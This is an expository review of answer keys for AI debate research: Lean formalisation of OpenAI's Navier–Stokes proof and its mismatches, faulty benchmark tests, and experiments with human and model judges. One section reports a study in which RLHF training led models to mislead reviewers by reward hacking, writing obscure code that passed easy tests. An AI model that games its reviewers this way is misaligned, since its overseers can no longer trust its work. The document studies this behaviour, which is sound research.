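Someone already knew at least a partial answer to every First Proof problem. With open problems, researchers can record expert opinion before anyone knows the answer, but most open problems stay open. Liu reports that Aletheia went through 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and solved four open ones on its own. At that rate, it would solve about six from a list of 1,000.

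A problem can also be listed as open after it has been solved. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and a program checked versions written in Lean. One of those problems, number 397, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others were open, but Liu describes them as minor and within reach of known methods, and experts don't disagree about a problem that nobody has tried hard to solve.

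The UQ project (2025) covered a wider range of subjects, with 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. It used AI models to screen candidate answers before people assessed them. The best model's answers passed the screen on 15% of the questions. Passing does not establish that an answer is correct, and many of the questions have no formal statement that a proof or computation could settle.

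OpenAI's October release was much larger. According to Liu, the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems, but about half were unverified at release. Researchers could still ask specialists what they believe about the unverified results before anyone checks them.

A few recent results have the right form for a test. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody knew whether one with 668 rows existed until August 2026, when three researchers working with Claude announced matrices of that size and of the 11 other sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known. A laptop can check the 668-row matrix in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Whether such a matrix exists would be a usable question if someone had polled specialists in July, although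 most would probably have guessed correctly, since a long-standing conjecture says that it does.

Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding a construction with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. This is a clear case of a great mathematician being wrong, but the published conjecture shows only what he expected, not how many other experts agreed. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, which is strong evidence that it is correct but is still a form of refereeing.

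### What a debate test would have to record

First Proof asked its contributors to write down in advance how novel and difficult each problem was. For problem 8, they estimated a 40–50% chance that an advanced AI system would give a clear and correct proof of the hardest step, but none of the four solutions passed. The contributors already knew the answers, and a debate test would also need answers from specialists who didn't. If researchers had asked other topologists about problem 7 and most had said that the space can always be shrunk to a point, their answers would have shown that the contributors' false start was a common error among experts.

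Researchers could also build questions from the referee reports. The unproved claim in the solution to problem 8 is a good candidate, because specialists have studied it and think it is probably true but can't yet prove it. Researchers would first need to state the claim precisely and record each referee's confidence separately.

The natural way to check the solutions that passed is to write their proofs in Lean. A complete formal proof would confirm the theorem, and also the AI's argument if it followed that argument closely. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, since the argument might be wrong or the person formalising it might have run out of time. To show that a rejected solution is wrong, researchers would need to identify the faulty step and refute it, as the referees did with their counterexample on problem 3.

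Checking all 17 passing solutions in Lean would still give only a small sample, covering seven problems. Even if Lean confirmed every solution, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October 2026 under similar rules. Each new batch could add a few more cases if someone recorded the referees' separate opinions and paid for the checks.

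## How far a proof checker or test suite can serve as the answer key

Translating the First Proof solutions into Lean would let a program check them, so the answer key wouldn't depend on referees' opinions. People would still have to state what the program checks, and a mistake in that statement can put a wrong answer in the key. Test suites for code have this weakness and others.

### What Lean guarantees

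A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement and a proof. A fairly small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, a few standard axioms and earlier steps. A skeletal formalisation such as Mochizuki's can assume unproved steps, either as new axioms or with the placeholder "sorry". Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, including these gaps, so a reader can quickly check whether a proof is complete. If it is complete and the kernel has no relevant bugs, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if the proof is 13 million lines long.

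The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Lean can't check whether that statement matches the question people asked, whether that question was the one they cared about, or whether the formal proof follows the argument in an accompanying paper. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced in September 2026, raises all three problems.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians want to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars for an answer. Its official problem statement has four options. Options A and B require a proof that smooth flows stay smooth forever when no external force acts on the fluid. Options C and D require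 an example of a breakdown, and they allow an external force.

On 8 September, OpenAI claimed to have proved options C and D of the prize problem in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 agents running an internal model found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

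OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is a written proof of 166 pages. According to its main theorem, for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force that sets a resting fluid in motion and drives its speed to infinity at time 1, while the fluid's energy stays bounded.

The proof starts with a flow and derives the force from it. OpenAI explains that any flow of an incompressible fluid satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever balances them. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while that force stays smooth. The flow in the proof is a thin, spinning column that shrinks towards a point. When the time left before the blow-up falls by a factor of 100, the speed in the column rises about tenfold and its volume shrinks about a thousandfold. Energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so it falls to about a tenth. The column alone would need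 an unbounded force around its edge, so the proof adds small, rapid waves there whose average push cancels the unbounded part.

### Whether the formal statement says what people asked

If the translator had left out the requirement that the force be smooth, the theorem would be easy to prove, because one could take a flow that blows up and define the force to fit. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would not answer the Clay problem. A faulty definition of "smooth" somewhere else in the code could have the same effect and would be harder to notice.

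*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of a definition that fails unnoticed. In simplified form, let n be the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because every number is itself plus zero. But a standard Lean function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and it accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, although a mathematician would object that r was never defined.

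Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every definition of this general kind, whether the number it describes exists. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The theorem rules out an automatic translator that works perfectly on all possible texts, but people can still check particular statements. Researchers with 200 test questions need only settle whether the objects in those 200 exist, and the question writers will usually know.

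In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who criticized the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed that 56% of the target statements were done, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved from an algebraic geometry book appeared to be exactly those already in Lean's main library, Mathlib. These complaints concern individual books and don't give an error rate for all 26, but they show that a project can have thousands of theorems accepted by Lean and still contain badly wrong translations.

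### Whether the formal proof matches the written one

Many mathematicians accepted OpenAI's theorem before they had understood its 166-page proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, as saying that the Lean code compiled and that the community seemed to agree on that basis that the proof was correct. Successful compilation is good evidence for the theorem, provided the formal statement expresses it correctly, but much weaker evidence for the written argument.

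Bastounis and colleagues give a small example in which a model corrected a false proof while translating it into Lean, so Lean's acceptance did not show that the original proof was valid. The claim, which is true, is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a false proof in which p(x) factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0, p(x) is 1 but the product is −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof, it returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

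The model had changed the argument, which the usual procedure allows. A model revises its code until Lean accepts some proof of the statement. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

As with the 11 OpenAI preprints, a debate question has to specify whether it is about the claim or the written proof. Lean's acceptance would be a good answer key for the claim, but if it were used in a debate about the written proof, a judge who rightly agreed with a critic pointing to x = 0 would be marked wrong.

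Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. The written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the input to control m derivatives of the solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker estimate.

The number of derivatives comes from writing the functions in the lemma, which repeat in two directions, as sums of waves with different frequencies. Solving the equation can magnify a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, and taking m derivatives magnifies it by about kᵐ more. Each bounded derivative of the input guarantees a factor of 1/k in the size of the wave. With m + 4 derivatives, a wave contributes at most about k^(m+1)/k^(m+4), or 1/k³. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near k is roughly proportional to k, so together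 they contribute about 1/k², and the sum over all frequencies is finite. The sum is also finite with m + 5 derivatives, where the total at each frequency is about 1/k³. With m + 3 the total would be about 1/k, and the sum would be infinite.

This calculation supports the written estimate. The extra derivative does not invalidate the theorem, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. The mismatch still matters because Lean checked a different estimate from the written one.

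In another example, the written proof bounds a term involving pressure by using one measure of the difference between two possible solutions. The Lean version also uses a measure of how steeply that difference changes, and reaches its bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare. They expect more mismatches, including in OpenAI's separate proof about fluids without friction, though they report only a preliminary examination of that proof.

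They explicitly make no claim about whether the written Navier–Stokes proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI's code repository describes its contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers. That description would also fit a Lean proof that reaches the same theorem by partly different steps, so it gives no assurance about each lemma.

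Lei and Ren have since reworked the written argument into a more readable account, published in two parts as *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (September 2026) and *Part II* (November 2026). They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematical contribution, though they introduce a new model to explain the core of the flow. Their papers are evidence that specialists can follow the main construction, but they also need refereeing, and a correct rewritten proof would not show that every line of the original is correct.

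### Whether it was the question people cared about

Even a faithful formal statement can express a question that few experts had in mind. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports that most specialists think about Navier–Stokes without an external force and regard OpenAI's force as contrived. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved." Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach with a force, replied that all known fluids are under some external force, so including one makes sense.

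On the Friday before that article appeared, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) posted *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, which proves that OpenAI's construction depends on its unusual force. They consider flows that share two features with OpenAI's. The flow averaged around the central axis grows at certain limited rates, and in a small core around the point of blowup the flow is exactly symmetric about that axis. They prove that such a flow cannot blow up there if the force is real analytic and its values and first two derivatives in space stay bounded, conditions that zero force meets.

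The values of a real analytic function in a small region determine its values everywhere in a connected space. If the force is analytic in space, the flow is too at each moment before the possible blowup. Because the flow is symmetric in the core, it must then be symmetric throughout the region. Constantin and colleagues show separately that a symmetric flow with those growth rates stays finite. This argument does not apply to OpenAI's force because the force contains functions that fade smoothly to exactly zero across a whole region, which a nonzero analytic function cannot do.

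Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu (2026) extended the result in October in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flows with rotationally invariant curl*. Their result doesn't require the force to be analytic if its curl, which measures how the force makes the fluid rotate locally, is symmetric about the axis.

Howlett writes that OpenAI's method can never be extended to the problem without a force. That is correct for any flow that keeps both features, but a flow that lacks one of them could still blow up. Constantin and colleagues say they have not verified OpenAI's construction.

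On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming such a blowup without an external force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they had not yet released a numerical data file needed to check a key step. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed that month's results in order of how well "digested" they were, and put a proof for frictionless fluids first.

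Suppose researchers preparing a debate test had asked fluid dynamicists in August whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Many would have assumed there was no external force. If the researchers had marked those who said no as wrong in September, they would have blamed the experts for an ambiguity in the question. The question would have to specify option C, with its smooth force, just as the Monty Hall question has to state its rules. A check can settle that version, but it can't settle which version deserves more attention.

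The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", Hindustan Times reports. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. Port wrote on 3 December in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the institute had not yet formally offered the prize.

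### Why tests mislabel code

A test suite compares a program's results with the expected ones, but only on inputs that someone chose, so it checks less than a Lean proof does. The date-checking code from the earlier example treats every fourth year as a leap year, so it wrongly accepts 29 February in 2100, 2200 and 2300. Those are 3 dates in a list of about 146,100 covering 400 years. Someone picking 1,000 dates from that list at random would have only about a 2% chance of including one of the three. A tester who knew the rule for century years would find the fault with a single date.

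Tests can also reject a correct program. Suppose the task is to make a program refuse impossible dates, and the hidden test requires the exact message "Invalid date". A program that refuses those dates with the message "No such date" would fail, even though the task didn't specify the wording. A test suite might also check for a feature that wasn't part of the task.

Tests can reject correct solutions, and SWE-bench Verified shows how common this can become. The benchmark consists of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, and tests decide whether a model has solved them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. This means at least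 16% of the full benchmark was faulty. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the full benchmark because the audited tasks weren't a random sample.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training, which makes unfair tests more damaging. If a test requires a detail that appears only in the project's original fix, a model that has memorized the fix will pass, and a model that solves the problem independently may fail. A debate judge who correctly preferred the independent solution would be marked wrong.

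Answer keys in mathematics can fail too, even when each answer is just a number. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a corrected version of FrontierMath, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all the problems in the benchmark. An error in a problem doesn't always change its answer, so the share of wrong answers in the key may have been lower. But a program that compares two numbers perfectly will still reject a correct answer if the number in the key is wrong. (Researchers who run debates between AI models have dropped some datasets because of bad labels.)

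### How a faulty key blurs a gain

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The experts are right on 800. After the debates, the judge corrects 100 of their 200 errors and overturns 50 of their right answers. The judge is therefore right on 850 questions, a gain of 5 percentage points over the experts.

If the key is wrong on 10% of the questions, spread evenly, 10 of the 100 corrections appear as overturned answers, and 5 of the 50 overturned answers appear as corrections. The judge's measured accuracy is then 78% and the experts' is 74%, so the measured gain shrinks to 4 points.

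| Answer key | Apparent corrections | Apparent overturned answers | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 | 50 | +5 points |
| Wrong on 10%, spread evenly | 95 | 55 | +4 points |
| Wrong on 10%, repeating expert errors | 50 | 100 | −5 points |

Losing a point makes the gain harder to distinguish from chance. With a sound key, the 95% margin of error would shrink to the measured gain of 5 points at about 230 questions. With the evenly spread errors, the measured gain would be 4 points, and the margin would not shrink to that size until about 360 questions. Adding more questions would narrow the margin further, but the measured gain would still be a point too low.

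The faulty key distorts the correction share more. Experts appear to make 260 errors, but on 80 of those questions the experts were right and the key was wrong. The measured correction share is 37%, while the true share is 50%. If the experts were right on 95% of the questions, about two-thirds of their apparent errors would come from the key. The better the experts are, the more carefully researchers need to check any question on which the key contradicts them.

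The last row of the table assumes that the key repeats half of the experts' 200 errors and that the judge corrects half of those repeated errors. The key could repeat errors if the people who wrote the tests shared the programmers' misunderstanding. The judge's true accuracy is still 85%, but the experts score 90% against this key, so a real gain of 5 points looks like a loss of 5 points. A larger test with the same fault would only make researchers more confident of the wrong conclusion.

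### Repairing the key

Comparing independent checks can expose many errors. If two checks are each wrong on 10% of two-answer questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18%, which researchers can then investigate, and give the same wrong answer on only 1%. In practice the mistakes are often related. Two test suites written from the same unclear instructions can require the same wrong result, so it helps if the person writing one suite works from the original request without seeing the other suite.

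Volunteers combined several safeguards when they checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released the 17-million-line Lean proof, which he had found with Claude, in November 2026. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. The volunteers had run several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

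More checkers would not have helped if they had all received the wrong statement. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two separate tools also confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. People had to make sure that Mathlib's statement was right, but it is tiny compared with the proof.

Most questions in a debate test will not already be stated in Mathlib. Researchers could ask two people to write each one in Lean independently, then prove the two versions equivalent and test the definitions on simple cases. For the Navier–Stokes question, a reviewer might try to prove the formal statement by choosing whatever force fits the flow. If that worked, the statement would be missing the smoothness requirement. Researchers should finish this review before the debates, when they make their other advance choices.

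If a debate is about a particular step in a written proof, the researchers need to formalise that step separately. For Lemma 8.6, they would use Lean to check the estimate with m + 4 derivatives, exactly as written. That would settle whether the estimate is true, but a person would still have to judge whether the written proof's reasons for it are valid.

Researchers should also recheck the questions on which the judge and the key differ. In the example with evenly spread errors, there are 220 such questions, and a perfect review of them would find 85 of the 100 errors in the key. But it would raise the measured gain from 4 points to 6, which is more than the true 5, because it would correct every error that had lowered the judge's score and none that had raised it.

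Only questions on which the judge and the experts disagree affect the gain, so a perfect review of all 150, whichever side the key supports, would restore the gain to 5 points. The correction share would still be too low, because the key would count 75 questions that both the judge and the experts got right as errors by both. To correct for this, reviewers also need to check a sample of the questions on which the judge and the experts agree. They should see the question and the evidence but not who gave which answer, since they may otherwise defer to the experts.

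## Experiments with human judges

Several teams have had people judge AI answers to questions whose correct answers were already known. Many of the judges were novices. The researchers hope that a novice judging a question experts can answer is in a similar position to an expert judging a question nobody can answer yet.

### Non-programmers judging code

A group at New York University applied this idea to code and described two pilots in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. In earlier debate experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see. The NYU group instead wanted judges who could see everything but lacked the skill to understand it.

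Each judge saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was correct. They could use a search engine. The right output came from a test case in a published set of programming problems, and GPT-4 made up the wrong one. The judges were five people who couldn't program but had judged debates for Khan and colleagues. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, all on the same four questions.

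In the first pilot, with easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo, the judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In the second, with harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, they were right in 8 debates and 9 consultancies. The 95% interval for 8 out of 10 runs from 49% to 94%, so the pilots can't show which format is better.

The group dropped the project mainly because the models argued poorly for wrong answers. One GPT-4 Turbo consultant had to claim that "Hello world" contains a sentence beginning with the word "I". When the judge asked for evidence, the consultant appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer. It refused less often on harder questions, but on those the model defending the right answer also made many mistakes.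 One judge accepted a correct answer because the consultant kept repeating the same four intermediate values, although one of them was wrong.

The judges made two errors in the first pilot, both on a function that resembles a program for converting numbers to another base. A correct converter turns 8 into 22 in base 3, because 8 is 2 × 3 + 2. This function subtracts 3 at each step instead of dividing by 3, so it returns 222. Anyone who recognises what the function is meant to do may choose 22. A test case written for a working converter would also give 22, so the answer key for such a question has to come from running the code that the judge sees.

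The NYU group does not count the pilots as evidence against debate. They reason that if a lone consultant can't fool the judges, the experiment doesn't reproduce the danger debate is meant to address. They suggest training models to argue persuasively for false answers. They didn't record programmers' answers, and any programmer could have found the right output by running the function.

### Programs that mislead reviewers

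The NYU group struggled to make models misleading on purpose. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could make models misleading without anyone intending it. The study compared people's judgments of the same models before and after this training.

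For code, ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program on their own tests. The answer key was a set of about 34 tests per problem. For reading, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. The answer key was the consensus of three to five readers who had no time limit. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task.

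| Task | Reviewers' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Reading, trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers approved their answers more often. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to win the judge's approval without giving better answers. On the first reading task, reviewers were less accurate than chance. The increase in reviewers' errors is well supported for reading (p = 0.003 in both cases) but only just significant for code (p = 0.049), where nine of the ten student reviewers made more errors after the training.

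The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. These were typically few and simple, so wrong programs could pass them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but misled the students. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and the students easily found its error.

For code, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, rather than using rewards from people. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that students wrote about 2.4 simple tests each. A model trained this way was always likely to learn to pass easy tests. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters. Models trained on the full answer key instead misled people far less.

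Results with untrained debaters may therefore be too optimistic. The students caught 70% of wrong programs before the training and 52% after it, and debaters trained to win might become harder to judge in the same way. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and others as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, though the judge in that experiment was a model.

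### Critics for experienced programmers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used more experienced reviewers. The OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in code, and compared it with contractors who reported a median of five years of Python experience. The contractors spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and look things up.

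To make the answer key, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. The researchers asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. A planted bug is useful as an answer key because the contractor who inserted it knows where it is, even if every reviewer misses it. But the code may also contain other bugs, so a reviewer who reports a different one may also be right.

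CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. On errors ChatGPT made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they didn't know some of the libraries and some bugs were hard to spot. They add that some programmers could surely beat the models.

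The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones. They usually kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mostly by removing its mistakes.

This experiment recorded what experienced people found without help, and an answer key showed what they had missed. But a reviewer who doesn't mention a bug hasn't necessarily concluded that the code is correct. To find out whether the contractors disagreed, the researchers would have needed to ask several of them whether the same program was correct and how confident they were.

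Later models became strong critics in other fields too. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, code, law and Lojban (an invented language), with errors that experts had marked or explained. Models and, for some of the sets, other experts then tried to find the errors. On medical questions chosen to be hard for models, a single clinician correctly described the error in 34% of flawed solutions, and the best model did so in 80%. Several clinicians had contributed to the answer key, and together they might also have done better than one clinician alone. On surgery and Lojban, experts and the best model scored about the same.

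The experts often disagreed about code. They read arguments about whether a program was correct and explained what was wrong with the faulty arguments. Their explanations matched the recorded ones only 60% of the time, and 26% of the time when an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of these items may be ambiguous. Explanations were compared using a language model, so some of the apparent disagreement may also come from its errors. The real disagreements could supply disputed items. If two experts blame different lines for a program's failure, someone can fix each line in turn and rerun the program to see which fix works.

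### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Recchia and Mangat also took part in an experiment on how people check an AI system's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Experts in each field wrote the questions or helped adapt them, and verified the answers.

Participants first said how likely each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew would usually be right, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half of them received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

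GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so participants could have scored 75% by copying its answers. After hours of research, their final answers were right on 74% of questions without the guidance and 73% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.19).

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many participants took the lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI was correct. Experts also thought that, for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39% of its suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

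The same team had earlier tested a very short form of debate with 192 people and the older model GPT-3.5. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who could question it answered 69% correctly, significantly worse than the model alone, and people who also read one argument for each answer got 73%, not clearly different from the model alone. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2022 in which short debates also failed to help people answer questions about stories.

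The team also re-examined the transcripts from the trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a model did better on exam questions than people or the model alone. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. The team suspects that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy raises the score, but people who use it won't catch the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves. The evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations.

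### Debate and people's first beliefs

Carro and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 507 responses. The 100 questions covered ten topics, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. For each question, the researchers took a true statement published by a source such as NASA and wrote a false one of similar length and detail. No experts in those fields checked the statements.

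Participants first chose between two general claims, such as that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used this choice to keep the numbers of participants with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal, removing some responses at random if needed. Participants then answered a specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and gave up. They stated how confident they were, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. A separate group took part in consultancies instead.

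Since each participant answered the same question twice, the results show how many minds changed in each direction.

| Format | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers overturned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 51.3% | 48.8% |

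Consultancy changed more judges' minds than debate did, but about equally toward and away from the correct answer. It also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without improving accuracy. The accuracy gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correction for the number of tests).

Accuracy after debate was still modest. Its 95% interval runs from 47% to 67%, so the judges may have ended no better than chance. They had also started below 50%, so random changes of mind would have raised their accuracy towards 50%. But if the 23 people who changed their answers had been a random sample of the group, nine or ten of them would have started with the right answer, and only four did. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, so this is reasonable evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, though it doesn't show that they became reliable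 judges.

Accuracy rose from 20% before the debate to 44% after it among people who started with the wrong general belief, and from 62% to 70% among those who started with the right one. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

The researchers also put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and combined their votes, giving confident votes more weight. The groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. In a separate test, discussing the question after the debate did not improve people's accuracy further. The weaker AI models that served as judges showed no consistent benefit from debate. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, those models were already right about 80% of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people did.

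### Novices in place of experts

None of these studies tested expert judges on disputed items. McAleese and colleagues had experienced reviewers and an answer key, but didn't look for programs on which the reviewers disagreed. Recchia and colleagues recorded disagreement among experts, but settled it with other experts' opinions. Most of the remaining judges were novices, and experts could answer or look up most of the questions.

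Experiments with novices can show whether someone can use a debate to answer a question that they couldn't answer alone. If debate never helped novices, there would be less reason to expect it to help experts, but it still might. The theory of debate assumes a judge who can check one step, and a non-programmer may be unable to check even one line of code. *Confirmation bias* also notes that the bias it reports may not carry over to expert judges, who would find the answers easier to evaluate.

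Success with novices may not carry over either. Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have weak beliefs. An expert who is wrong may have held the belief for years and know many arguments for it. Erdős rejected the right answer to the Monty Hall problem even after seeing a decision tree. So the 35% of wrong answers that debate corrected does not estimate the correction share, which concerns questions that experts get wrong.

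The debaters' task also changes when the experts are wrong, because most of what they have written supports the wrong answer. A debater defending the truth to a novice who is wrong about supersonic aircraft can draw on everything experts have written about the subject. The NYU group suggested training a model to argue well for wrong answers, which would make the test harder for novices but wouldn't reproduce this problem. To reproduce it, researchers need questions that the experts got wrong.

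## Experiments with model judges on code, logic and mathematics

Model judges are cheap enough to read thousands of debates, so they provide most of the evidence on questions with checkable answers. In these experiments, a weaker model judges debates between stronger ones, and researchers compare its verdicts with an answer key. The 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and others used this design for mathematics, code and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate's gains over consultancy were small or mixed. In earlier experiments, where the judge could not see the story being debated, a debater could win by quoting the right passage. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of debate's early success came from finding such evidence. A mathematics problem has no hidden passage to quote, so the judge has to check an argument.

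In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. They paired GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Debate was less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Judges who saw only the proposed answers, without any speeches, did as well or better in nearly every comparison.

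Debate reduced the judge's accuracy most when both debaters were wrong. In one format, two GPT-5-mini debaters each wrote a program, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. The same could happen on a disputed item if experts are split between two wrong answers.

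### A critic who may agree

In May 2026 Elasky and Nakasako, now working with Goyal, tried stronger models and a format with only one solution. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The judge can see the problem and the solution throughout, and decides at the end whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same proposer but no critic.

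The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, which tests each program on a set of inputs, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI. In every pairing, the debater was better than its judge at solving the tasks. The difference was largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on competition mathematics. The table gives the judges' macro-F1, which averages how well they recognise right solutions and how well they recognise wrong ones.

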